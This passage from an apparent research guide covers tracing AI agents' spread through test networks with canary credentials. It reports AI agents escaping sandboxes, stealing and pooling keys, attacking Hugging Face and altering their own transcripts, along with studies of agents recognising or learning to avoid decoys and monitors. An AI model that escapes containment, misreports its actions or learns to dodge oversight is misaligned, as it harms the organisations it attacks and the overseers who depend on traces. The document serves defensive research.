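An alert identifies the machine but not the agent, so if two agents are running on machine B, the researcher needs to find out which one used the key. The researcher can usually do this by checking the source port in the alert against B's process record. Giving each agent a separate identity, which the proxy to the model checks, provides a useful second source of evidence.

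Without those records, an agent's behaviour may help to identify the model it runs on. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that release credentials only after an agent completes tasks such as stating which model it runs on or writing a short record of a change. A classifier then compares the writing with samples from known models. Using both the agents' statements and their writing, the method picked the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of cases. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their statements became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

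The same researchers also identified the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, in 92% of runs with four candidates. They used behavior such as how long the harness waits for a slow command. Neither method can tell two copies of the same agent apart, so neither would have helped in the Toronto experiment. The methods could help in tests like Palisade's, where a Claude agent may leave a Qwen agent running on the next machine.

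Pasquini and colleagues exploit another habit that could spoil a trace. Some harnesses mask secrets in a tool's output before the model reads it, and the agent may then present the masked version, which the collector wouldn't recognise as a marker. The researcher should check each harness for this by repeating the earlier scripted test with the agent's own tools reading the file.

When agents share notes, a key's route no longer shows the route any agent took. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes agents that stole keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a common pool. If one of those keys had been a marker, its use would have identified the application it came from, but any agent with access to the pool could have used it. Clubic (2026) reports that agents on another of Amazon's decoys posted their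 findings in a chat channel and discussed what to do next.

In a range, the server that stores the notes can log who wrote and who read each entry. Suppose the agent on B posts key A at 10:20 and the agent on D reads the post at 11:45, two minutes before the alert. The researcher can then draw the key's route as A→B→notes→D. This route doesn't show how the agent got onto D, because it had to be running there before it could read the post. It is therefore better to draw separate diagrams for agents and secrets than to combine them into a single path.

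Researchers can also search for markers in the requests that agents send to their model. Moses (2026) explains that Amazon discovered the shared pool because the agents' requests to its decoys included their working memory. In a range, every request to a model passes through the researcher's proxy, so a search there shows which agents had a marker in their notes and when. The claims in those notes still need checking, as Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into every target on their lists.

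Clock errors are the easiest of these problems to prevent. If D's clock were an hour slow and the alert used D's time, D would appear to have been the second machine instead of the third. The researcher should order events by the clock of the decoy service or the collector, and compare every machine's clock with it before and after the run. Some errors are obvious from the records, such as when an agent appears to have used a key before the script planted it. If two events are closer together in time than the largest difference between the clocks, the path should mark their order as unknown.

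### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how far investigators can get with logs alone. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack. According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

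The attack began in a sandbox at OpenAI, where agents exploited a flaw in the proxy they used to install software. They took over a code-testing service on the internet and used it as a base to submit malicious datasets to Hugging Face. One trick made a server return its own files, including secrets and tokens, and another made it run the agents' code. The agents then reached the cluster's other machines, the cloud account, the internal network and the company's source code.

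Hugging Face could join the two halves of this path because it retrieved some of the agents' logs from their base while stopping the attack. It matched the commands in those logs with its own platform's records and used an open-weight model to decipher most of the encrypted payloads. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents went through the full log to reconstruct the timeline.

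Markers could have provided a link even if the attackers' logs were never recovered. The base had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's cluster, so the agents sent results back through the company's public interface and through datasets they had created there. If each server had held a different canary key among its secrets, an attempt to use one would have identified the server the key came from, whatever route it had taken. The first break-in would not have triggered an alert, because the agents got in through software flaws.

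Planted keys might also have helped to distinguish between routes that led to the same machine. SC Media (2026) analysed two public repositories in which the agents had stored tools and stolen files, and recovered 510 of the 544 items. In about eight and a half hours, the agents gained full control of a host machine by three independent routes. If each route had exposed its own key, later alerts could have shown which routes the agents relied on.

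One of those repositories contained a working Amazon credential that the agents had stored two to three hours after it was issued. Anyone on the internet could have copied it and used it until it expired at 00:13 the next morning. If it had been a marker, an alert from an unfamiliar address might have come from an agent or from a stranger who had found the repository. OpenAI reports that its agents also used credentials that other organisations had exposed in public. Such keys have no planting record, so the reconstructed path can start only where an agent first used one.

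The hardest part to reconstruct is which agent did what. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to OpenAI's records, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the roughly 700 attackers were among about 1,200 agents that had shared a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If one agent posted a canary key there, any of the others could have used it and triggered an alert, and all the alerts would have come from the same base.

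The two investigations also reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The second account has better evidence because it draws on the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. No marker could have settled this, since the agents would have used the same keys for either purpose.

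Even OpenAI's records were incomplete and not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct timestamps, which may be slightly wrong, and their data left out a small fraction of the activity. The agents had also found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, all on a small scale. If each of ten agents in a simulated network independently had a 7% chance of altering its transcript, the chance that at least one did so would be 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, based on public evidence, also reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work there.

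A researcher who scores markers against the agents' transcripts could mark a correct step as wrong if a transcript is inaccurate. The host computer can record the virtual machines' network traffic and disk changes from outside them, and the proxy can keep a copy of everything that passes between the agents and the model. Where a transcript disagrees with these outside records, the researcher should go by the records and investigate the difference.

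## Whether AI agents recognise the markers and how they might learn to avoid them

Reconstructing a path from markers depends on agents using the markers they find. An agent may overlook a marker, but the researcher can then move it or plant more. The agent may also suspect that a credential is planted and try it anyway, which raises the same alert as an unsuspecting attempt. If it suspects the credential and leaves it alone, the collector receives nothing while the agent keeps spreading, and this is the only one of the three cases in which the agent evades tracing by stealth.

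Even partial avoidance would make complete traces much rarer. In the earlier example, three machines each hold 12 credentials, two of them fake. If the agent has a 50% chance of recognising and skipping each fake, the chance of an alert on one machine falls from 57.6% to 32.6%, and the chance of a complete trace falls from 19.1% to 3.5%. The gaps would also be misleading, because they would come mostly from the agents best at spotting traps, which may be the ones that spread furthest.

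A missing alert alone does not show that an agent avoided a marker. The agent that ignored every decoy in one of Ghifiardi's studies had access to a real key, so it may not have needed the decoys. To establish avoidance, the researcher has to know that the marker's text reached the model and that the agent would have used a working credential in the same place.

### Suspecting a trap and attacking it anyway

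In *Honeyquest for LLMs*, Prinos, Brush and Denton tested how well models recognise traps. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing and summarises the study in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). They showed 21 models 174 samples of what an intruder might see early in an attack, such as file listings and web server logs. The samples contained harmless lines, real weaknesses and traps. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps. This produced 10,962 decisions, three for each model on each sample. They compared the models with 47 people who had taken the original questionnaire, which *Honeyquest* (2024) introduced as a quick way to measure how tempting a decoy is.

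The models took the bait in 78.5% of cases and the people in 37%. Rates for individual models ranged from 61% to 92%. When a model wrote that something looked like a trap, it still attacked the target 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and took 73% of the bait, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mentioned one in 10% and took 68%.

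Horizon3.ai concludes that recognising a trap does essentially nothing to predict whether a model will resist it, as the rank correlation between the two was only +0.08. With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The company also argues that more capable models are no more resistant, but its own chart casts some doubt on this. Opus 4.6 took the bait 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%, while OpenAI's rate fell from 82% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5. Tracebit also found more capable models harder to deceive.

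The comparison with people may exaggerate how easily traps fool the models. The models also identified more of the real weaknesses, 77.6% compared with 44% for people. Both differences would appear if the models marked more lines than people do, and a questionnaire gives little reason to mark fewer, because attacking a trap on paper has no consequences.

The models judged written material, and no agent moved through a network. As hrbrmstr points out, each model answered a single fixed prompt without tools or memory, and the study covered only reconnaissance, not lateral movement.

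Models' actions often differ from their stated judgements. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* (2026) describes tests by the password-manager company 1Password in which leading models could identify a phishing page when asked, but entered real passwords into an attacker's fake login page when given an inbox, a password vault and a routine job. By contrast, Opus 4.8 took 73% of the bait in a written test but never submitted a planted secret in 80 live runs by Roh and colleagues, although it may have tried some and discarded them.

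*AgentLSD* (2026) recorded every request that agents made to decoy pages and honeytokens during live runs. In runs with traps, agents using Gemma-4 31B took the bait 39% of the time, those using GPT-OSS 120B 47% and those using DeepSeek-V4 57%. When the agents first requested a decoy, Gemma's reasoning rose to nearly twice its average length and DeepSeek's to about one and a half times. A manual reading of their runs suggests that both models often recognised the deception and moved on. They spent a median of about four steps on decoy pages, compared with about 14 for GPT-OSS.

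If an agent recognises a marker only after using it, the researcher has already received the alert, but the agent now knows that the network contains traps and may avoid markers on the next machine. Researchers should therefore record whether each marker was the first that the agent had met, and compare how often agents use first markers and later ones. If agents often use the first marker but rarely use later ones, the markers would be good enough for detecting spread but poor for tracing it.

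### Agents that expect decoys

Tracebit's June benchmark found that canaries gave early warning in most successful attacks. Tracebit told some of the agents that deception might be present, and reports that the rate of full compromise was 3% for those agents and 20% for the others, across 599 scored runs in total. If half the runs used agents that had been told, about 9 of those runs ended in full compromise, compared with about 60 of the others, which is far too large a difference to put down to chance.

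The rate of full compromise may have fallen because the agents avoided the canaries, because they became slower and more careful with everything, or because they decided that the whole account was a test and gave up. The rate alone doesn't show which, and the explanations have very different consequences for tracing. Suppose the agents in the earlier example, where markers traced 21 of 60 moves, had no warning. If warned agents make 20 moves and the markers trace 7, the share traced is still 35%, so the warning has reduced spread without making the tracing worse. If the markers trace only 2, the agents are probably avoiding them.

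Prinos, Brush and Denton acknowledge that Tracebit's result conflicts with theirs, according to hrbrmstr, and say that the environment, prompts or types of decoy could explain it. Another possible reason is that marking traps is part of every Honeyquest participant's task, so all its models were in effect warned. Falling for a trap also has worse consequences for a live agent than for a model filling in a questionnaire.

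The content of a warning probably matters too. In a later test, Tracebit planted a false security report that labelled real targets as canaries, which led agents to avoid them. In Honeyquest, by contrast, a model's own suspicion usually didn't stop it. Agents may therefore give more weight to a definite written claim than to their own doubts, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

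OpenAI recommends that companies use deception partly because of the doubt it creates. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Tracebit, OpenAI argued that an agent has to slow down if any credential it finds might trigger an alert. Slowing the agent helps a company under attack, but in a tracing experiment it changes the behaviour under study. The effect of such doubt isn't well understood in people either. Reeves and Ashenden write in *‘It's Not Paranoia If They're Really After You’* that attackers are becoming aware of deception technology, but that little is known about how this changes their behaviour inside a network.

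The researcher should decide what to tell agents about markers before the first run and keep it the same throughout. It also helps to search the range's documents and emails for mentions of decoys, since one stray note could warn agents in a run meant to give them no warning.

### Restraint or suspicion in Siren

An agent may also leave a credential alone because it thinks it has no right to use it. Anthropic's Siren, published in November 2026, tests this kind of restraint by leaving something useful just outside Claude's sandbox. Anthropic built 26 sandboxes with five common tools and gave each an easily found configuration mistake or flaw. Leaving therefore takes little skill, so the test measures whether Claude chooses to leave. Some prompts stress urgency or encourage Claude to look everywhere, but none gives it permission to leave. A second sandbox, with no internet connection, surrounds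 the first.

Clubic reports that six models went through more than 1,700 scenarios. Misuse rates fell from 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5 to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the four newest models. Anthropic ran the models without their usual safeguards. According to elbalad.news' *أنثروبيك تنصب فخا لعملاء الذكاء الاصطناعي*, the company says the rates are not the probability of the same behaviour in real use.

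The improvement may have come from newer models learning to respect limits, or from their realising more often that they were in a test. In either case, the markers would raise no alert. An agent that leaves credentials alone out of restraint should do the same with real ones, so a finding of little spread on the simulated network should hold on a real one. An agent that leaves them alone because it suspects a test might behave quite differently on a network it believed to be real.

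Suspicion rose as misuse fell. The four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43 to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Clubic reports that the researchers don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from suspicion or training.

A rough calculation suggests that the suspicion the models expressed can't explain the whole improvement. Assume, generously, that a model which voices suspicion never misuses anything. Mythos 5 voiced it in at least 29% of scenarios, so its 25.8% misuse must have come from the other 71% at most, a rate of at least 25.8/0.71 = 36.3% among scenarios without suspicion. If a newer model had that same rate and voiced suspicion in 67% of scenarios, it would still misuse the material in

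(1 − 0.67) × 36.3% = 12.0%

of all scenarios. The highest rate among the newer models was 1.6%. Something else must have made them more careful when they voiced no suspicion, unless they often suspected a test without writing it down.

Training is the most likely explanation for the improvement. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic added examples of staying within limits to its supervised training and to some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's two creators, said this could be a main reason. In Mythos 5.2, use of the outside material fell during reinforcement learning. But training on scenarios like these could also teach a model what such tests look like, so evidence that training worked doesn't rule out that the model suspects it is being tested.

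Other experiments conflict on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets to reach their goals, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. But O'Rahilly says in *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) that other experiments at the company suggest Claude keeps to limits better when it takes a situation to be real. Both may be true, because the experiments used different models and temptations.

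A model's statements are also weak evidence of what it believes. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes Anthropic's admission that it had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about its beliefs when analysing the incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. In its second analysis, Anthropic replayed parts of the transcripts, asked separate questions and examined the model's internal activity. Researchers can apply the simplest of these methods, replay, to markers by restoring a run to the moment before the agent reads a planted credential, making the surroundings look more or less like a test, and counting how often the agent uses the credential in each version.

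More realistic surroundings can reduce suspicion. AISI adapted the evaluation tool Petri to imitate a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and models considered the possibility of a test much less often than they did with Petri itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's ability to tell tests from real use separately from its tendency to do so. A tracing experiment needs the same distinction, because a model might identify every marker when asked but never consider during an attack whether something it finds is a marker.

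### How agents could learn to avoid markers

AI agents might learn to avoid honeytokens from published descriptions of them. People have written openly about honeytokens since 2003, so the training data for today's models probably includes a great deal about them. The Honeyquest results suggest that this has taught models to describe traps more than to avoid them. Tracebit expects its own research to enter training sets before long, but nobody knows how much difference that would make.

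A published description of a particular range poses a more specific risk, because agents with internet access could look up any markers it lists. CAISI warns that once a benchmark is public, such agents may find its solutions on the sites that host it, and evaluators have already seen agents look up answers this way. There is no comparable evidence of agents looking up a list of markers.

A short text can also get a model to act on what it knows. After its first tests, 1Password gave each of eight models a brief document on security. Serious failures dropped sharply, and several models, including all three from Anthropic, had none in repeated runs. The failures involved phishing and leaked passwords, so the result doesn't show that a similar text about honeytokens would work. But people can build avoidance directly into an agent. Pasquini and colleagues cite work in which attack agents could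 skip machines they suspected of being honeypots.

Rewards could teach avoidance without anyone intending it. Suppose that, in training, an agent earns *v* for a credential that works and loses *c* for one that raises an alert. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that a credential is a marker, using it pays on average only when (1 − *p*)*v* > *pc*, which is the same as

*p* < *v*/(*v* + *c*).

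If the gain from a working credential equals the loss from an alert, the agent should try any credential that it thinks is more likely real than fake. If the loss is nine times the gain, it should skip any credential with more than a 10% chance of being fake. On a machine where 2 of the 12 credentials are fake and the agent can't tell which, each has a 16.7% chance of being fake, so at that ratio the agent should skip all 12.

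An agent that can't recognise markers can therefore avoid them only by also giving up working credentials. Companies that sell decoys emphasise this trade-off. Thinkst argues that agents pursue their objectives so doggedly that they are at least as vulnerable to canaries as people are. Tracebit doubts that anyone can easily train a highly effective attacker that doesn't fall for deception, though it admits that it is biased. But the same trade-off makes the penalty dangerous. An agent that found any reliable difference between markers and working credentials could avoid the penalty and still use the working credentials, so training would reward it for finding one.

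There is some evidence that models can learn to evade monitors through reinforcement learning. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, says that models may learn to do this because it is the most efficient way to get their reward, and that the problem was mainly theoretical until recently. Siren shows that a model's use of planted material can fall during reinforcement learning, but not that the model learned to recognise it. It is still conjecture that a reward based on alerts would teach agents to avoid markers in a range.

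The evidence for memory across runs is stronger. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026) describes an experiment by Irregular in which a log of earlier, stopped runs was enough for agents on all four models tested to get past a tripwire. In a tracing experiment, agents could get this kind of memory from anything that survives the reset between runs, such as a shared notes server or a folder the researcher forgot to rebuild.

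Agents could also warn each other. Help Net Security reported that later agents in AISI's tests used instructions an earlier agent had left in public, and Tracebit's false report shows that a written claim can keep agents away from a target. These results make it plausible that one agent could use a marker, work out what it was and tell the others, but they don't show agents doing so. In a network like Toronto's, where agents shared every password they found, a single message might stop agents from using a marker for the rest of the run. The researcher can check for this by searching the agents' messages for mentions of traps and comparing how often agents use markers before and after the first mention.

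### Comparing markers with matching credentials

The best test for avoidance compares each marker with a working credential that resembles it. On each machine, the researcher plants two credentials of the same type, with similar names and equally plausible purposes. A script randomly assigns one to be a canary credential and the other to be a working scoped credential, and enters the choice in the planting record. The agent should not be able to tell them apart before it tries them.

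| Working credentials | Markers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses them | The agent uses them | No avoidance |
| The agent uses them | The agent leaves them | It can tell them apart |
| The agent leaves them | The agent leaves them | Restraint, suspicion of the whole range, or an easier route |
| The agent leaves them | The agent uses them | The markers are more tempting than the researcher intended |

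The researcher should record whether the agent tries the marker or the working credential first in each pair. An agent that starts with the working credential gets in and has no reason to try the marker, so counting every use would make agents appear to avoid markers even if they couldn't recognise them. An agent that can't tell the two apart will start with the marker half the time. For such an agent, the chance of a result at least as lopsided as 5 marker-first runs out of 20 independent runs, in either direction, is about 4%. For 6 out of 20 it is about 12%, so an experiment of this size can reveal only strong avoidance.

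If agents clearly prefer the working credentials, the two groups of credentials differ in some way the researcher hasn't noticed. The researcher should find and remove the difference before running the experiment again. The planting record helps because it shows what the script did differently for each group.

The pairs can also reveal restraint. If an agent told to spread reads both credentials, uses neither and never mentions a trap in the transcript, it may be declining to use credentials that nobody gave it. GitGuardian's test, in which the model used none of the credentials it found, would have been easier to interpret if it had included working credentials for comparison.

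Researchers can measure the effect of a warning by running the experiment with and without one. *Rouxii* (2026) takes this approach, running two versions of an attack agent on the same test network, one given knowledge about deception and one not. Each run ends with structured questions about what the agent thought was a decoy, and the researchers check the answers against a record of how that run was set up. Asking at the end is important because a question about decoys during the run would itself warn the agent.

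Those questions should cover the working credentials too. If an agent calls 8 of 10 markers suspicious but also 7 of 10 working credentials, it distrusts nearly everything and is not good at recognising markers. Claude Opus 4.8's 98% in Honeyquest is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a model that mentions traps in almost every answer may be expecting them more than finding them.

### Keeping the markers unfamiliar

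Changing the markers between runs limits what an agent can gain from remembering earlier runs. Fresh keys aren't enough if every run puts the same kind of key in the same folder, because an agent could remember the folder. The script that plants the markers should also vary their types, names, locations and number, and leave some machines without any. The working credentials have to vary in the same way, or the variation would set the markers apart.

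Varying the arrangement of markers makes runs harder to compare, because a marker in a busy folder will raise more alerts than one in a quiet folder, whatever the agent has learned. The researcher can list possible arrangements in advance and assign them to runs at random, so that early and late runs get a similar mixture. If agents then use markers less often in later runs but use working credentials as often as before, they have probably learned something about the markers. If both rates fall, the agents have become more cautious in general.

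Researchers should also keep alerts out of anything that trains or selects agents. A reward that falls when an alert arrives can teach agents to avoid markers. Stopping a training run at each alert has much the same effect, because the agent loses whatever reward it would have earned afterwards. Even without training, a researcher who tries ten versions of an agent's instructions and keeps the one whose agent spreads furthest with the fewest alerts will favour instructions that happen to avoid markers. Researchers should send alerts only to the people who reconstruct the agents' paths, and should keep transcripts that discuss markers out of training data.

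Even a reward that ignores alerts could discourage agents from using canary credentials, since trying a credential that grants no access wastes time. Scoped credentials don't have this problem, because an agent that avoids one loses access it could have used. When agents train for many rounds in the same range, the researcher should rely mainly on scoped credentials for tracing and keep canary credentials for occasional tests.

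Finally, the researcher should reserve a set of markers that no agent has encountered, along with the arrangement of machines and documents around them, only for checking whether agents have learned. Suppose agents use a familiar marker in 3 of 10 runs and a comparable unfamiliar one in 9 of 10. If familiarity made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. A low rate for both would suggest that the agents avoid markers in general or are reluctant to use any credential they find. The researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the agents use the matching working credentials.

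Amazon takes similar precautions with a benchmark that tests whether models can tell real software flaws from code that only looks dangerous. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (2026) reports that the company published all 14,822 samples but withheld the answers and scores submissions itself. It also mixed in 5,127 samples that don't count towards the score. Many samples come in pairs, one vulnerable and one safe, that differ by a small change. A group that publishes a range could likewise release the machines and documents without the planting record, and include some credentials that don't count towards the results.

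A held-back set of markers becomes less useful each time someone uses it, because agents may leave notes about it and text sent to a company's model leaves the researcher's control. Running an open-weight model on the researcher's own machines avoids the second problem. For models available only through a company, the researcher can divide the set into small batches and use each batch only once. The used markers can then go into the published version of the range so that other groups can repeat the experiment.
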